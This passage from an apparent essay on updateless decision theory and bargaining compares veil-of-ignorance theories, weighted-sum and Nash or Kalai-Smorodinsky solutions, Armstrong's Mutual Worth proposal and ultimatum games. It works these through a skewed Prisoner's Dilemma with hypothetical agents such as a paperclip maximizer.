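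Harsanyi's choosers have an equal chance of being anyone, so they prefer whatever gives the highest average utility. Rawls's choosers, as *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* explains, can't assign any probabilities to who they will turn out to be. Rawls expected them to be cautious and make the worst position as good as possible. If one treats the payoffs in the worked example as a measure of how well off each player is, and leaves out randomised policies, the two methods can disagree:

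| Stakes factor k | Submission: advantaged, disadvantaged | Mutual cooperation: advantaged, disadvantaged | Better on average | Better worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5, 0 | −2, −4 | Submission | Mutual cooperation |
| 10 | −5, 0 | −2, −20 | Submission | Submission |

Submitting gives a better result on average when k is above 1.5. Under Rawls's rule, submitting is better only when k is above 2.5, because the advantaged side is the worse off of the two if it submits.

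At even odds, an updateless agent makes the same choice as Harsanyi's choosers, but its real prior may be far from even. An updateless duke whose birth was never in doubt doesn't have to imagine himself as a peasant, as the veil of ignorance would require. Rawls hides facts about birth and talent because people should not tailor principles of justice to their own advantages. The updateless agent ignores only what it learned after the point where its prior starts. If that prior makes it 95 per cent likely to be advantaged, it will prefer a policy under which the disadvantaged side submits, even if that looks unjust.

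Someone behind the veil also has to imagine being another person, with that person's tastes. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2007) explains that the chooser must be able to say whether it is better to be Adam in one situation or Eve in another. Harsanyi showed that consistent preferences of this kind amount to an exchange rate between Adam's units of utility and Eve's. An updateless paperclip maximizer needs no exchange rate, because it imagines itself on the other side of the game still wanting paperclips.

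Rawls based obedience on a natural duty to comply with just institutions, and Harsanyi based it on moral commitment. These grounds may persuade a person with a sense of justice. The paperclip maximizer has no such sense, so its reason to obey must come from the value of the policy.

### Gauthier's informed bargainers

David Gauthier tried to do without a sense of justice or a veil of ignorance. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he imagined self-interested bargainers who know who they are and what advantages they have. He thought they should become "constrained maximizers", who sometimes give up utility to follow a joint plan close to the one they would all have agreed on. In return, other people who can recognize this disposition will cooperate with them. Like a supporter of UDT, Gauthier argues that if a disposition is worth having, it is rational to act on it.

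But Gauthier's bargainers wouldn't agree to the submission policy. He places the imagined bargain after the toss, so the advantaged player already knows its side and won't accept less than the −3 it can get from mutual defection. It might agree to mutual cooperation, which gives it −2. If it always cooperates, the disadvantaged player has to make concessions too, by cooperating at least two-thirds of the time. At exactly two-thirds, the advantaged player averages −3 and the disadvantaged player about −13.3.

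Gauthier's bargain is also hypothetical. He later answered an objection like Dworkin's by saying that keeping the bargain brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. The ideal is attractive, but a purely self-interested agent has no particular reason to share it.

One critic illustrated the problem with an eccentric who offers $10 million to anyone who acquires, for a few hours, the disposition to tear out a handful of hair on hearing the word "Eureka". Most people would do well to accept. But if someone never received the offer, it would be absurd for her to tear out hair just because she would have accepted it.

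UDT avoids this absurdity. The policy "tear out hair only after taking the money" earns the same $10 million as the policy of always tearing it out, so an updateless agent has no reason to adopt the latter. In the skewed game, no policy that requires less of a sacrifice brings the same benefit. If correlated choice holds, the opponent submits when advantaged only if the agent also submits when advantaged. UDT therefore recommends keeping an agreement that the agent would have made only when what the agent does now affects what it could have expected in the other branch, and it weights that effect by the branch's prior probability.

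### A second toss

Binmore has a more practical objection. He thinks people use something like the original position to settle everyday questions, such as who goes through a door first, but he denies that they are committed to the result. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he accuses Rawls and Harsanyi of wishful thinking on this point. Two people who discussed a Prisoner's Dilemma behind a veil would probably agree to cooperate. But when they played, each would do better by defecting, so both would defect unless something outside the game held them to the agreement.

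In Binmore's theory, the veil of ignorance works like a lottery over roles, and a person who dislikes the result can ask for another draw. The economist Robert Sugden, commenting on Binmore's *The Origins of Fair Play*, described this as a right to demand a re-run of the whole exercise after learning one's role. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, explains that players can make these appeals between rounds of what Binmore calls the game of life, and that none of the rules for making them is binding.

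If the players are ordinary, this makes the submission policy fail. Every toss makes one player the advantaged player, who will get 2 less by submitting than by mutual defection. That player asks for a second toss, whoever is advantaged after the second asks for a third, and so on, so nobody ever submits.

Binmore concludes that if an outside power enforces the deal, people behind the veil will choose the deal with the highest weighted sum of utilities. Without enforcement, they can keep only a bargain that no one has a motive to reopen, and he argues that this leads to an egalitarian rule. Each person's gain over the status quo is then proportional to a "social index", a weight that depends on the culture and the situation.

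With mutual defection as the status quo, submission fails this test whatever the weights, because the advantaged player's gain is −2. Mutual cooperation gives gains of 1 and 10, so it passes if the disadvantaged player's index is ten times the other's. If the indices are equal, the disadvantaged player always cooperates and the advantaged player cooperates about 72 per cent of the time, which gives each a gain of about 1.6. Binmore has in mind people who will deal with each other again, and even these bargains wouldn't hold if they met only once, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

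Binmore's favorite example is the vampire bat, which is likely to die if it goes about sixty hours without blood. A bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate, and is much more likely to do so for one that has helped it before. The fed bat has little at stake and the hungry one has its life, so the exchange is skewed, and the advantaged side gives way. But a bat that feeds tonight may go hungry tomorrow, which Binmore calls a veil of uncertainty. Behind a veil of ignorance, by contrast, people who know who they are pretend that they might become someone else.

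The worked example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the players meet repeatedly, with a new coin toss each time, and that after each game there is a probability δ of another. If either player breaks the submission policy, both defect from then on. An advantaged player who defects saves 2 now and loses an average of 14 in every later game. It does better to submit when

2 ≤ 14δ / (1 − δ)

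which means when δ is at least 1/8. Even a causal agent that updates will give way under these conditions. If one toss fixes the sides for good, however, the advantaged player loses 2 in every game by submitting, and no value of δ makes that worthwhile.

An updateless agent can give way in a single game because it doesn't ask for the second toss. If its policy were to ask whenever it turned out to be advantaged, its opponent would have the same policy, because their choices are correlated. They would never settle, and mutual defection would leave each with an average of −16.5 instead of −2.5. The agent therefore enforces the bargain on itself. Binmore doubts that such an internal commitment mechanism exists in nature. He asks why it would be evolutionarily stable, and points out that nearly all experimental subjects end up defecting after playing the Prisoner's Dilemma for money about ten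 times. That is a good reason not to expect evolved creatures to act updatelessly, but it doesn't show that nobody could build an updateless agent, or that such agents would do badly against each other.

Binmore would also deny that the agent is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Economists of his school define a player's payoffs by its choices, so if defecting on a known defector has a higher payoff than cooperating, the player would choose to defect. By this definition, an agent that knowingly submits reveals that it prefers submitting, and the payoffs in the table must be wrong. Supporters of UDT instead use payoffs to measure something the agent wants, such as paperclips, and treat which choices best serve that goal as a separate question. On their definition, the agent does take its own worst outcome, and whether it should is still an open question.

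### Agreements signed in time

Players who sign an actual agreement before the toss avoid Dworkin's objection. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers such agreements about the world after artificial general intelligence. In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each side's utility is the logarithm of its resources, each values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each is far better for both, as long as they sign while the outcome is uncertain. Once one side's chance of winning reaches about 92 per cent, it no longer wants an equal split.

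Here both sides gain because they dislike risk, while in the skewed game they gain because their stakes are unequal, but the timing problem is the same. Signing doesn't remove Binmore's objection either. Forethought acknowledges that a power confident of taking almost everything would have a strong reason to break the agreement, and that no higher authority could stop it. Its suggestions include growing in step, so that neither side can win by a single betrayal, and designing AI systems to enforce the terms even against whoever built them. Agents that update need some arrangement of this kind, even if they sign sincerely.

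### What people do when they know their role

The 2010 thread claims that people already give way when they have less at stake. *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2011) bears only indirectly on this claim. In a dictator game, one player decides what both players get, and the other has no say. Dictators in this experiment could choose selfishly, give up some money to increase the total (a generous choice), or give up some money to reduce the total (a spiteful one).

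The experimenters compared choices with and without role uncertainty. Under role uncertainty, subjects say what they would do as dictator before they learn whether they will have that role. In the table, the figures marked "about" are 100 per cent minus the reported figures.

| Choice | Role uncertain | Role known |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to increase the total | 64% | about 20% |
| Selfish | about 35% | 69% |
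| Pay to reduce the total | 1% | 11% |

The generous option is much like cooperation by an advantaged player, because the recipient gains more than the giver loses. Most subjects chose it when they might turn out to be the recipient, but only about one in five did when they knew they were the dictator. Iriberri and Rey-Biel similarly found that spite almost disappeared when subjects were unsure of their role.

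Role uncertainty gave a selfish subject no ordinary reason to be generous, because each subject's choice counted only if they became the dictator and had no effect on what another dictator would do. Some subjects may have assumed, like Hofstadter's superrational players, that others would think as they did. Others may have found it easier to sympathize with the recipient when they might become one. The percentages can't separate these explanations, and only the first involves anything like correlated choice.

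The column for known roles matters more for the thread's claim, and its results are discouraging. If people gave way whenever the other person had more to gain, the subjects would have chosen the generous option in both conditions. But they were deciding about sums of money in an experiment, while the commenter's example set ten cents against a life. People who are selfish over a modest difference in stakes might still give way when the difference is enormous.

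The comparison also doesn't show whether people keep to a policy after learning their role. To test that, an experimenter would have to let subjects choose under role uncertainty, tell them they are dictators, and then let them choose again. If most of those who were generous at first kept their choice, they would be acting roughly as the updateless player does, and if most switched, they would be acting as Binmore expects.

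People who give way without being asked may not be thinking about the other person's stakes. In his comment on Binmore's lecture, Sugden used the example of two drivers who reach a crossroads from opposite directions, one of whom wants to turn across the other's path. In his experience, whoever arrives first goes first. Drivers follow this rule because they expect others to follow it, and they don't need to imagine a bargain or compare how urgent their journeys are. They do make way for an ambulance, but everyone can tell from its siren that a life may be at stake, and the law gives it priority.

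## Measuring stakes when the next bargain is unknown

Two strangers may want to give way to whichever of them has more at stake, but they have no signal, such as an ambulance siren, to show who that is, and they may not agree on what "more" means. If the lives game and the cents game were the only possible games, each player could compare its own stakes in the two, but that method doesn't work when there are more possible games.

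Suppose a human and a paperclip maximizer may face any of three equally likely bargains, and only one of the two agents can get its way in each.

| Bargain | Human's stake, in human units | Maximizer's stake, in paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 40 |
| Second | 10 | 20 |
| Third | 100 | 15 |

Each side could give way whenever it has less at stake than its own average, which is 37 for the human and 25 for the maximizer. The human then gives way in the first bargain and the maximizer in the third. But both give way in the second, and neither gets what it wanted. To avoid this, they need an exchange rate between paperclips and human units. The maximizer should win the second bargain if a paperclip counts for more than half a human unit, and the human should win if it counts for less. Any rate between 1/40 and about 6.7 human units per paperclip gives the same winners in the first and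 third bargains, so the exact rate matters only when the stakes are close.

### Fixing the weights in advance

Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 that the players choose such a rate once, before they know which game they will face, and never change it. If U₁ and U₂ are the two players' utilities and μ is the rate, they pick the outcome that maximizes U₁ + μU₂ in every game, even if one of them gets nothing.

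In his example, two people can split €4 evenly, or one can take €3 and the other €1. Chance also gives one of them the option of taking an aircraft carrier, which leaves the other with nothing. If they bargain after learning who has the option, a standard bargaining rule gives them a lottery with about an even chance that the player with the option gets the carrier or the other player gets €3. Before they know who will have the option, each can expect a quarter of a carrier and about a euro from this lottery. If they had agreed beforehand that whoever got the option would take the carrier, each could have expected half a carrier.

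If the players choose the largest possible U₁ + μU₂ in every game, no other plan can give them both a higher expected utility across all the games. Such a plan would also have a higher average U₁ + μU₂, so it would need a larger sum in at least one game, which is impossible because the players already chose the largest. Armstrong also proved the converse, that any plan the players can't both improve on in advance maximises some fixed weighted sum in each game, apart from ties. The games have to be independent, though. If one game is over a left shoe and the next is over the right, the value of winning the second depends on who won the first.

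In the worked example, only the advantaged player should cooperate under a wide range of rates. Let the rate μ be the weight on the second player's utility. When the first player is advantaged, it loses 2 by cooperating and the second player gains 30μ. If the second player cooperates, it loses 20μ and the first gains 3. So only the advantaged player should cooperate if μ is above 3/20. With the sides reversed, μ must be below 20/3 by the same reasoning. Any rate between 0.15 and about 6.7 therefore works at a stakes factor of 10, but at a factor of 2 the range shrinks to between 3/4 and 4/3.

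Armstrong acknowledged that choosing μ is itself a bargain, in which each player wants its own utility to count for more. The players have to settle it only once, and could use an ordinary bargaining rule or refer to something both value, such as money or energy. They also need some idea of which games are likely, because a value of μ that lowers a player's utility slightly in common games might lower it a great deal in rare ones.

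### Bargaining before or after the toss

The ordinary rules start from a disagreement point, which is what each player gets if there is no deal. *Barganing solutions* (2026), a set of lecture notes, makes the usual assumption that nobody will accept less than this. The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains over that point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, finds the most each player could gain, then picks the best outcome at which both get the same fraction of their own maximum.

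The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both leave no mutual gain unused, treat the players symmetrically and give the same result whatever units each player uses for its utility. Rachmilevitch states in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that, among rules with these three properties, only Nash's is independent and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is monotonic. Independence means that removing outcomes the players would not have chosen doesn't change their choice. Monotonicity means roughly that a player never loses by having better opportunities.

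If two players divide 10 units of something that both value at a constant rate, each gets 5 under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that the two solutions always agree, and split the surplus equally, when players can pay each other in something they both value at a constant rate. If the second player can't receive more than 5, the Nash solution is still 5 each, because the cap removes only outcomes that it didn't select. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first player 6⅔ and the second 3⅓, in proportion to the most each could get, which is 10 for the first and 5 for the second.

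Treutlein prefers the Nash solution for cooperation between distant civilizations, partly because of how it treats players with the same goal. If three players divide one unit of surplus and two of them share a goal, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives that goal half the surplus, as if only one player held it, while the Nash solution gives it two-thirds.

In the skewed dilemma, the two rules agree. If mutual defection is the disagreement point and the players bargain after learning their sides, both rules lead to mutual cooperation. Multiplying one side's payoffs by ten changes only the units, and both rules are designed so that units don't affect the outcome, so the result is the same as in an ordinary symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players bargain before the toss, each player's expected utility includes the large stakes on one side and the small stakes on the other, and both rules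 lead to submission by the advantaged side.

| Rule | Settled before the toss | Settled after the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Advantaged side submits (−2.5) | Both cooperate (−11) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Advantaged side submits (−2.5) | Both cooperate (−11) |
| Equal gains, in fixed units | Advantaged side submits (−2.5) | Disadvantaged side always cooperates, advantaged side about 72% of the time (−14.9) |
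| Largest sum, with equal fixed weights | Advantaged side submits (−2.5) | Advantaged side submits (−2.5) |

The figures in brackets are what each player could expect before the toss. In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson studied this dependence on when people settle, which he called the timing effect. The weighted sum avoids it because the average of the sums in separate games equals the sum of the averages. Bargaining afresh in each game amounts to changing the weights each time. After the toss, mutual cooperation has the largest sum only if one unit of the advantaged player's utility counts for between 6⅔ and 15 units of the disadvantaged player's. When the sides are reversed, the larger weight moves to the other player.

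Someone trained in economics objected in 2010 that players might have good reason to change the weights. They argued that people make agreements so that those with different aims can work together, so if new information suggests a different agreement, they might as well make one. An agent that updates will find this convincing. The objection is the same as the advantaged player's complaint, except that it is about the exchange rate instead of the policy.

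If the players could pay each other, even agents that update could reach the same division after the toss. Suppose one unit of money is worth one unit of utility to each player. Compared with mutual defection, submission leaves the advantaged player 2 worse off and the other 30 better off. A payment of 16 to the advantaged player would leave each 14 better off, which is what each expects from the submission policy before the toss. The human and the paperclip maximizer have no such currency, so they can even out their gains and losses only across games or across possible roles.

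### Control of the other's decisions

In *Gains from trade* (2013), Armstrong later proposed a way to set the exchange rate from the bargain itself, which he called the Mutual Worth solution. It scales each player's utility so that zero is what the player gets without a deal (its default point) and one is what it would get if it also controlled all the other player's decisions. The players then choose the outcome with the largest total of these scaled utilities.

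Armstrong's example is a meeting between a galactic republic and a slug that may own one leaf. The republic could gain at most that leaf, so on its scale the leaf is worth one. The slug could gain a galaxy's worth of leaves, and on its scale all of them together are worth one. A single leaf therefore counts for far more when the republic gets it, and the republic's preferences dominate the sum. Armstrong wanted this result because the republic has so much more to offer and wouldn't accept equal weights. But the republic also has almost nothing at stake, while the slug has a great deal. The scale therefore favors the republic, even though the republic is the side that should concede under the argument for giving way.

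Unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, Mutual Worth can leave one player worse off than if they had made no deal. Suppose the outcome with the largest total is worth 1/2 to one player and −1/4 to the other. The total is 1/4, against zero for no deal, so they choose it. If a player is equally likely to face this case and its mirror image, it expects

½ × ½ + ½ × (−¼) = 1/8

which is better than the zero it would get by refusing every deal that might cost it something. Armstrong gives the same argument against the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which would put both players at some equal level h on these scales. The largest total is at least 2h, so a player who gets each share half the time averages at least h.

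He expected losses to be rare. The two players' results can't add up to less than zero, and neither player can get more than one, so the results lie in a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and nobody can lose more than it might have gained. If the only available outcome falls at random in this triangle, the chance that somebody loses is one half. With five such outcomes to choose from, it falls to about 8 per cent. However, real outcomes don't scatter like this. A commenter replied that very good outcomes for both sides are hard to find and tend to cluster, so many meetings will offer none and the deal will move resources from one player to the other.

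The average of 1/8 has a deeper problem, because it adds numbers from two different scales. Suppose control of the other player's decisions is worth 10 paperclips to an agent in one meeting and 100 in the other. If the agent gets 1/2 in the first and −1/4 in the second, it gains 5 paperclips and loses 25, for an average loss of 10. One commenter argued that the proposal's expected advantage was therefore meaningless without a fixed unit. Armstrong answered that the agent could meet both cases on both scales. The 1/8 figure then holds if all four combinations are equally common, since the average result is 6.875 paperclips, or 1/8 of the average value of control. That is a much stronger condition than meeting each side equally often.

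The same change of scale removes the argument for submission. In the worked example, the default is −3 for the advantaged player and −30 for the other, and control would raise either player to 0. On the new scales, mutual cooperation is worth 1/3 to each player, for a total of 2/3. If the advantaged player submits, it gets −2/3 and its opponent gets 1, for a total of 1/3. Mutual Worth therefore selects mutual cooperation however large k is.

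Other scales that use only the game at hand have the same effect. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, a 2019 post on LessWrong, considers one based on how much an agent would pay to keep an enemy from making its decisions. In the skewed dilemma, the gap between the best and worst outcomes is 5 for one player and 50 for the other, so dividing by it again removes the factor of ten. If the players instead set their scales before the toss, each has a default of −16.5 and would get 0 with full control. Their units are then equal in both games, and the total is largest when the advantaged side submits.

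### When a small difference decides everything

Wei Dai tested the Mutual Worth solution on people dividing ordinary resources. In one case, Alice and Bob each own one unit. Alice values every unit equally, while Bob values anything beyond his first unit only a ninth as much, and anything beyond 1.9 units not at all. Because Bob can gain so little, at most 0.1 on his original scale, the solution multiplies his scale by ten. Each extra bit up to 1.9 units then counts slightly more for Bob than for Alice, so he ends up with 1.9 units and she keeps 0.1.

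In another of Dai's cases, both people value all resources equally, and one has slightly more than the other. Another participant illustrated this with people who have $1,000 and $1,100. The richer person could gain at most $1,000 and the poorer at most $1,100. Each dollar is therefore a larger share of the richer person's possible gain, so the poorer person must hand over everything. If the poorer person had started with $101 more, they would have received all the money instead.

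This can force a player to refuse an offer that would benefit everyone. Suppose Alice has x more than Carol, and somebody offers Alice y on condition that Carol gets y + 2x. Both would gain, but Carol would then be ahead by x and the solution would give her everything, so Alice has to refuse. A reply in the thread suggested fixing the default point before the offer, which helps only if the players can agree on when the bargaining began.

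Armstrong agreed that Dai had understood the solution. He explained that if both players value resources at a constant rate, the possible divisions lie on a straight line, and the largest sum is almost always at one end. He denied that ending in the middle is better in expectation, since a utility function should already include any aversion to risk. He also thought such cases would be uncommon, because people usually value each additional unit less than the last.

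Dai then asked about Alice's prospects before she knows whom she will meet. She is equally likely to meet Carol, who has slightly more than she does, or Dave, who has almost nothing, and each of the three values every unit of resources equally. If Alice has 100 units, Carol 101 and Dave 1, Alice loses 100 if she meets Carol and gains 1 if she meets Dave. She loses 49.5 units on average, compared with zero if she makes no deals.

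Armstrong replied that he had assumed complete ignorance about partners, and that Alice, who knows more, would reasonably prefer the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The conclusion would barely change if Dave had only slightly less than Alice, though Armstrong said it would. If Dave has 99 units, Alice still loses half a unit on average. She can win only from people who have less than she does, and when she loses, she loses all she has, so even odds of meeting someone richer or poorer are always unfavorable to her.

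One commenter thought that most agents would have a rough idea of how they compare with the partners they are likely to meet. That would weaken the assumption that players meet each case and its mirror image equally often. The sceptic can again ask for evidence of balance, which is harder to provide here than when a coin assigns the two sides. The players need balance in who is stronger, who gains from each deal, and how much control is worth to them when they gain.

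Treutlein rejects the solution because he thinks a compromise should leave everyone better off than no compromise. He extends this objection to other ways of putting utilities on a common scale. In one of his examples, dividing each player's utility by a measure of how widely it varies makes one player lose 1 while the other gains 3. He applies the objection to updateless players too, since they will have some prior about the trade and should join it only if that prior makes it favorable.

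An agent that is equally likely to be either player, and values a unit the same in both positions, gains 1 on average from that trade, so the trade passes his own test. In an appendix on Armstrong's solution, Treutlein points out that every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so maximising a sum does not set the solution apart. He also notes that the Nash solution can account for uncertainty about games if players apply it to their expected utilities across all of them. He seems right about both, and his second point removes most of the disagreement. Players can use the Nash solution once to settle the weights, as Armstrong suggested in 2010, and then keep those weights in each game.

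### Pretending to have more at stake

Any rule that responds to stakes gives players a reason to misstate them. Under Mutual Worth, a player gains by appearing to want little from the other side. One commenter pointed out that if the slug hardly cared about anything except its own leaf, its small wish for more would count heavily. Agents could also change what they actually want, so that they care less about whatever they don't expect to control. Another commenter feared that agents would spend a growing share of their resources on such changes and on seeking out partners whom the rule would force to make concessions to them.

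The profits from misreporting can be large. The person with $1,000 would normally lose it all to the person with $1,100. But suppose she reports a utility of 1 for having at least $1,999.99, 0 for anything from $1,000 up to that amount, and −100 for less. Her opponent values each dollar equally and can gain at most $1,000, so losing $999.99 counts as slightly less than one unit for him. Her gain of 1 is slightly larger than his loss, so she takes the money. Armstrong described this preference as one that a player might really have, but she could also invent it.

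He thought lying was a problem for bargaining in general. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), he recalled an earlier proof that liars can, in some situations, exploit any bargaining system that always produces efficient outcomes and meets a few other conditions. The proof still applies if the system calculates the default point from what the players report.

With fixed weights, a liar exaggerates its stakes instead. An advantaged player who convinces its opponent that it has a hundred times as much at stake gets 0 rather than −5, while its opponent submits and gets −50 rather than 0. If every advantaged player did this and every opponent believed it, each agent's expected payoff would be −25, the worst of any shared policy in the example.

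Correlated choice gives an updateless agent a reason to be honest. Suppose its opponent follows the same reporting policy with probability q and is otherwise always honest, and players believe each other's reports. Honesty is worth −2.5. Lying when advantaged is worth −25q, because the agent loses nothing unless its opponent lies too. The agent should therefore tell the truth if q is above 1/10. This threshold is low, though slightly higher than the 1/15 needed to submit at all. An agent could be confident that an opponent shares its rule about giving way but much less confident that the opponent shares its reporting policy.

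Friends who bargain repeatedly have a simpler remedy. One LessWrong commenter and his friends would each rate how much they cared about a decision from 1 to 5, and whoever gave the highest number decided. Everyone's ratings had to average about the same over time, so a person who rated dinner highly had to give lower ratings later. Strangers who meet once can't keep such a record. They could limit each player's average rating across all the games it might have faced, but then they would have to agree on a prior over those games, and a player could misreport its prior too.

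### A product in place of a sum

*Geometric UDT*, Demski's proposal for bargaining between the hypotheses in an agent's own prior, addresses the all-or-nothing results of adding up utilities. In its main example, people build a superintelligent machine without knowing whether humans value only rainbows or only puppies. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and the machine will soon discover which is true. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Under either hypothesis, humans care as much about what the machine would have done in the other possible world as about what it does in their own.

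| What the machine makes | Value if humans want rainbows | Value if humans want puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Whatever humans turn out to want | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An agent following ordinary UDT always makes rainbows, even after learning that humans want puppies. As with Alice and Carol, a small difference in what each side can gain determines the whole outcome. Demski's agent keeps its updating policy (the bottom row) because no other policy is better under both hypotheses. It gives up 5 units of expected value to guarantee that both kinds of human get something.

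A commenter thought that rainbows were the right answer. If someone would care equally about both worlds under either hypothesis, there is no point in finding out which world is real, and rainbows take less to produce. Demski agreed for people whose values are an even mixture of the two. But he meant the probabilities to represent uncertainty about which of the two sets of values a person already has. In that case, he would accept a lower expected value in return for a guarantee that holds whichever values are the true ones.

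When the agent treats the two sides of the skewed game as separate hypotheses, the same guarantee keeps the advantaged side from submitting. The size of the skew doesn't matter, because multiplying one side's gains by k multiplies every possible product by k.

*Geometric UDT* also considers giving more probable hypotheses more weight. One way is to raise each gain to the power of its probability. Treutlein reports that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten did this in 1972 for bargainers with private information. With this weighting, mutual cooperation is best in the worked example whenever the chance of being advantaged is between 40 and 60 per cent. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the advantaged side always cooperates and the disadvantaged side cooperates three-quarters of the time. This leaves the advantaged side with −2.75, so the protection is weaker but doesn't disappear.

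Demski notes that the chosen policy is also the best one under some prior, which he calls fair and which may differ from the agent's honest prior. For mutual cooperation to be the best policy at a stakes factor of 10, the fair prior would have to put the chance of being advantaged between about 87 and 94 per cent. An agent that knows a fair coin assigned the sides would therefore act as if it had been that likely to get the advantage, and its expected utility would be −11 instead of −2.5.

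Protecting a hypothesis makes sense when it may describe what people truly want and the agent could otherwise ignore it forever. The two outcomes of a coin toss don't need this protection from each other, because the agent wants the same things in both.

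## Ultimatums, where the sides differ in power

Both players in the skewed dilemma have the same two moves, and they differ only in how much the result matters to them. In other bargains, one side also has more power, as when an employer names a wage and an applicant with no other offers must accept it or stay out of work. An updateless applicant takes into account that it might have been the employer. If the advantaged side in the dilemma should submit for the sake of the role it might have had, perhaps a weak bargainer should accept a strong one's demands for the same reason.

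### Ten dollars and two roles

The standard model of such a bargain is the ultimatum game. An experimenter gives $10 to one player, the proposer, who offers part of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. They play only once. A causal agent playing as responder accepts a single cent, because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers a cent.

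Suppose two updateless agents share a policy and have even odds of being proposer or responder. If the policy gives the proposer y dollars and both agents value every dollar equally, each expects

½y + ½(10 − y) = 5

whatever y is. Offering and accepting a cent has the same value as splitting the money equally. The prior counts against refusals, which waste the $10, but it gives no reason to prefer one accepted split to another.

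The result changes if each extra dollar matters less than the one before. In the last column below, utility is the square root of the money.

| Proposer gets | Responder gets | Expected dollars | Expected square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 5 | 2.24 |
| $7 | $3 | 5 | 2.19 |
| $9 | $1 | 5 | 2.00 |
| $10 | $0 | 5 | 1.58 |

An equal split now has the highest expected utility under the prior. Starting from the 9 to 1 split, moving one dollar to the responder lowers the proposer's utility by 0.17 and raises the responder's by 0.41. But this depends on what the money is for. If both agents want only a $9 train ticket, a 9 to 1 split gives each an even chance of the ticket under the prior, while an equal split leaves both without one.

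The linear case is also very sensitive to the odds. An agent with a 51 per cent chance of being the proposer wants the proposer to keep everything, while an opponent with the same prior wants the responder to get everything. In the worked example of the skewed dilemma, at any odds from about 13 to 87 per cent, both players would rather the advantaged side submit than both sides cooperate.

The skewed dilemma has this wide range because the same payoff matters more on one side than on the other. The ultimatum game lacks that feature when a dollar has the same value to both players, but it is easy to add. Suppose a dollar is worth ten times as much to whoever is the responder. At even odds, a policy that gives the responder x dollars is then worth

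½(10 − x) + ½(10x) = 5 + 4.5x

which is 27.5 for an equal split and 50 if the responder gets everything. If a dollar is worth ten times as much to the proposer instead, the proposer should keep it all.

So the argument for giving way applies to a weak bargainer only if it also has less at stake, and often it has more. A hungry responder has little power because it needs the money too much to refuse, and in ordinary bargaining it will settle for a dollar. But its hunger also gives an updateless proposer who isn't hungry a reason to hand over all $10, provided that the proposer might have been the hungry one and that the two agents' choices are correlated.

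### Refusing in order to be offered more

People don't play the ultimatum game as causal agents would. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, an essay in which Adam proposes how to split $100 and Becky responds, reports that people usually refuse less than about 30 per cent and that most proposers offer half. The essay defends this behaviour on updateless grounds, by considering what commitments a person should make for both roles at once. Someone who would offer a cent as Adam and insist on $99.99 as Becky will get nothing from an opponent with the same commitments, while someone who would offer $50 and insist on $50 will always reach a deal with such an opponent.

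That reasoning rules out being greedy in both roles, but not being greedy as Adam and meek as Becky. Two players who offer a cent as Adam and accept a cent as Becky also reach a deal every time, and they average $50 too. A commenter made the related point that if one algorithm controls both players and prefers an 80 to 20 split in Becky's favor, it will choose that split without needing updateless reasoning.

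Refusal is easier to justify if the proposer can predict the responder. In the $10 game, a proposer who wants as much money as possible offers a cent to a responder that accepts anything, and $5 to one that refuses anything less. Once a $1 offer arrives, causal and evidential agents both accept it, because the offer is already fixed. An updateless agent may refuse, just as it pays Omega after losing the toss, because a policy of accepting $1 offers would lead proposers who can predict the agent to make such offers.

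Even an agent certain that it will always be the responder has a reason to refuse, because it gains from being predictable in that role. The argument therefore does not depend on the coin that assigns the roles. Updateless reasoning can lead a weak bargainer to resist demands that a causal agent would accept.

One sceptic imagined a game between anonymous accounts that change their names after every round, and asked whether anybody should still refuse a cent. The essay's defenders answered that in a world where people accept a cent, everyone gets offered a cent. This is true, but an anonymous proposer can base an offer only on what people in general do, and one responder's refusal hardly changes that. Another commenter compared the problem to overfishing, where anyone who fishes less has a smaller catch but shares the benefit with everyone else. To justify refusing, a responder needs some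 reason to think that many others will refuse along with it.

### Refusing only some of the time

A responder that always refuses less than $5 loses everything when it meets somebody with a slightly different idea of a fair share. A commenter under *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* recommended refusing low offers only part of the time. A proposer who offers x keeps 10 − x if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts with probability a, the proposer expects (10 − x)a, which is less than $5 as long as

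a < 5 / (10 − x).

The responder therefore accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer with a probability just under this limit.

| Offer | Limit on the chance of accepting | Proposer's average at the limit | Responder's average at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always accepts | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | 5/6 (83%) | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 5/7 (71%) | $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 5/8 (63%) | $5 | $1.25 |
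| $1 | 5/9 (56%) | $5 | $0.56 |

Because the responder stays just below the limit, any low offer earns the proposer slightly less than an offer of $5. A proposer who can predict the responder therefore has no reason to make a low offer, and if it does anyway, the responder still gets something on average.

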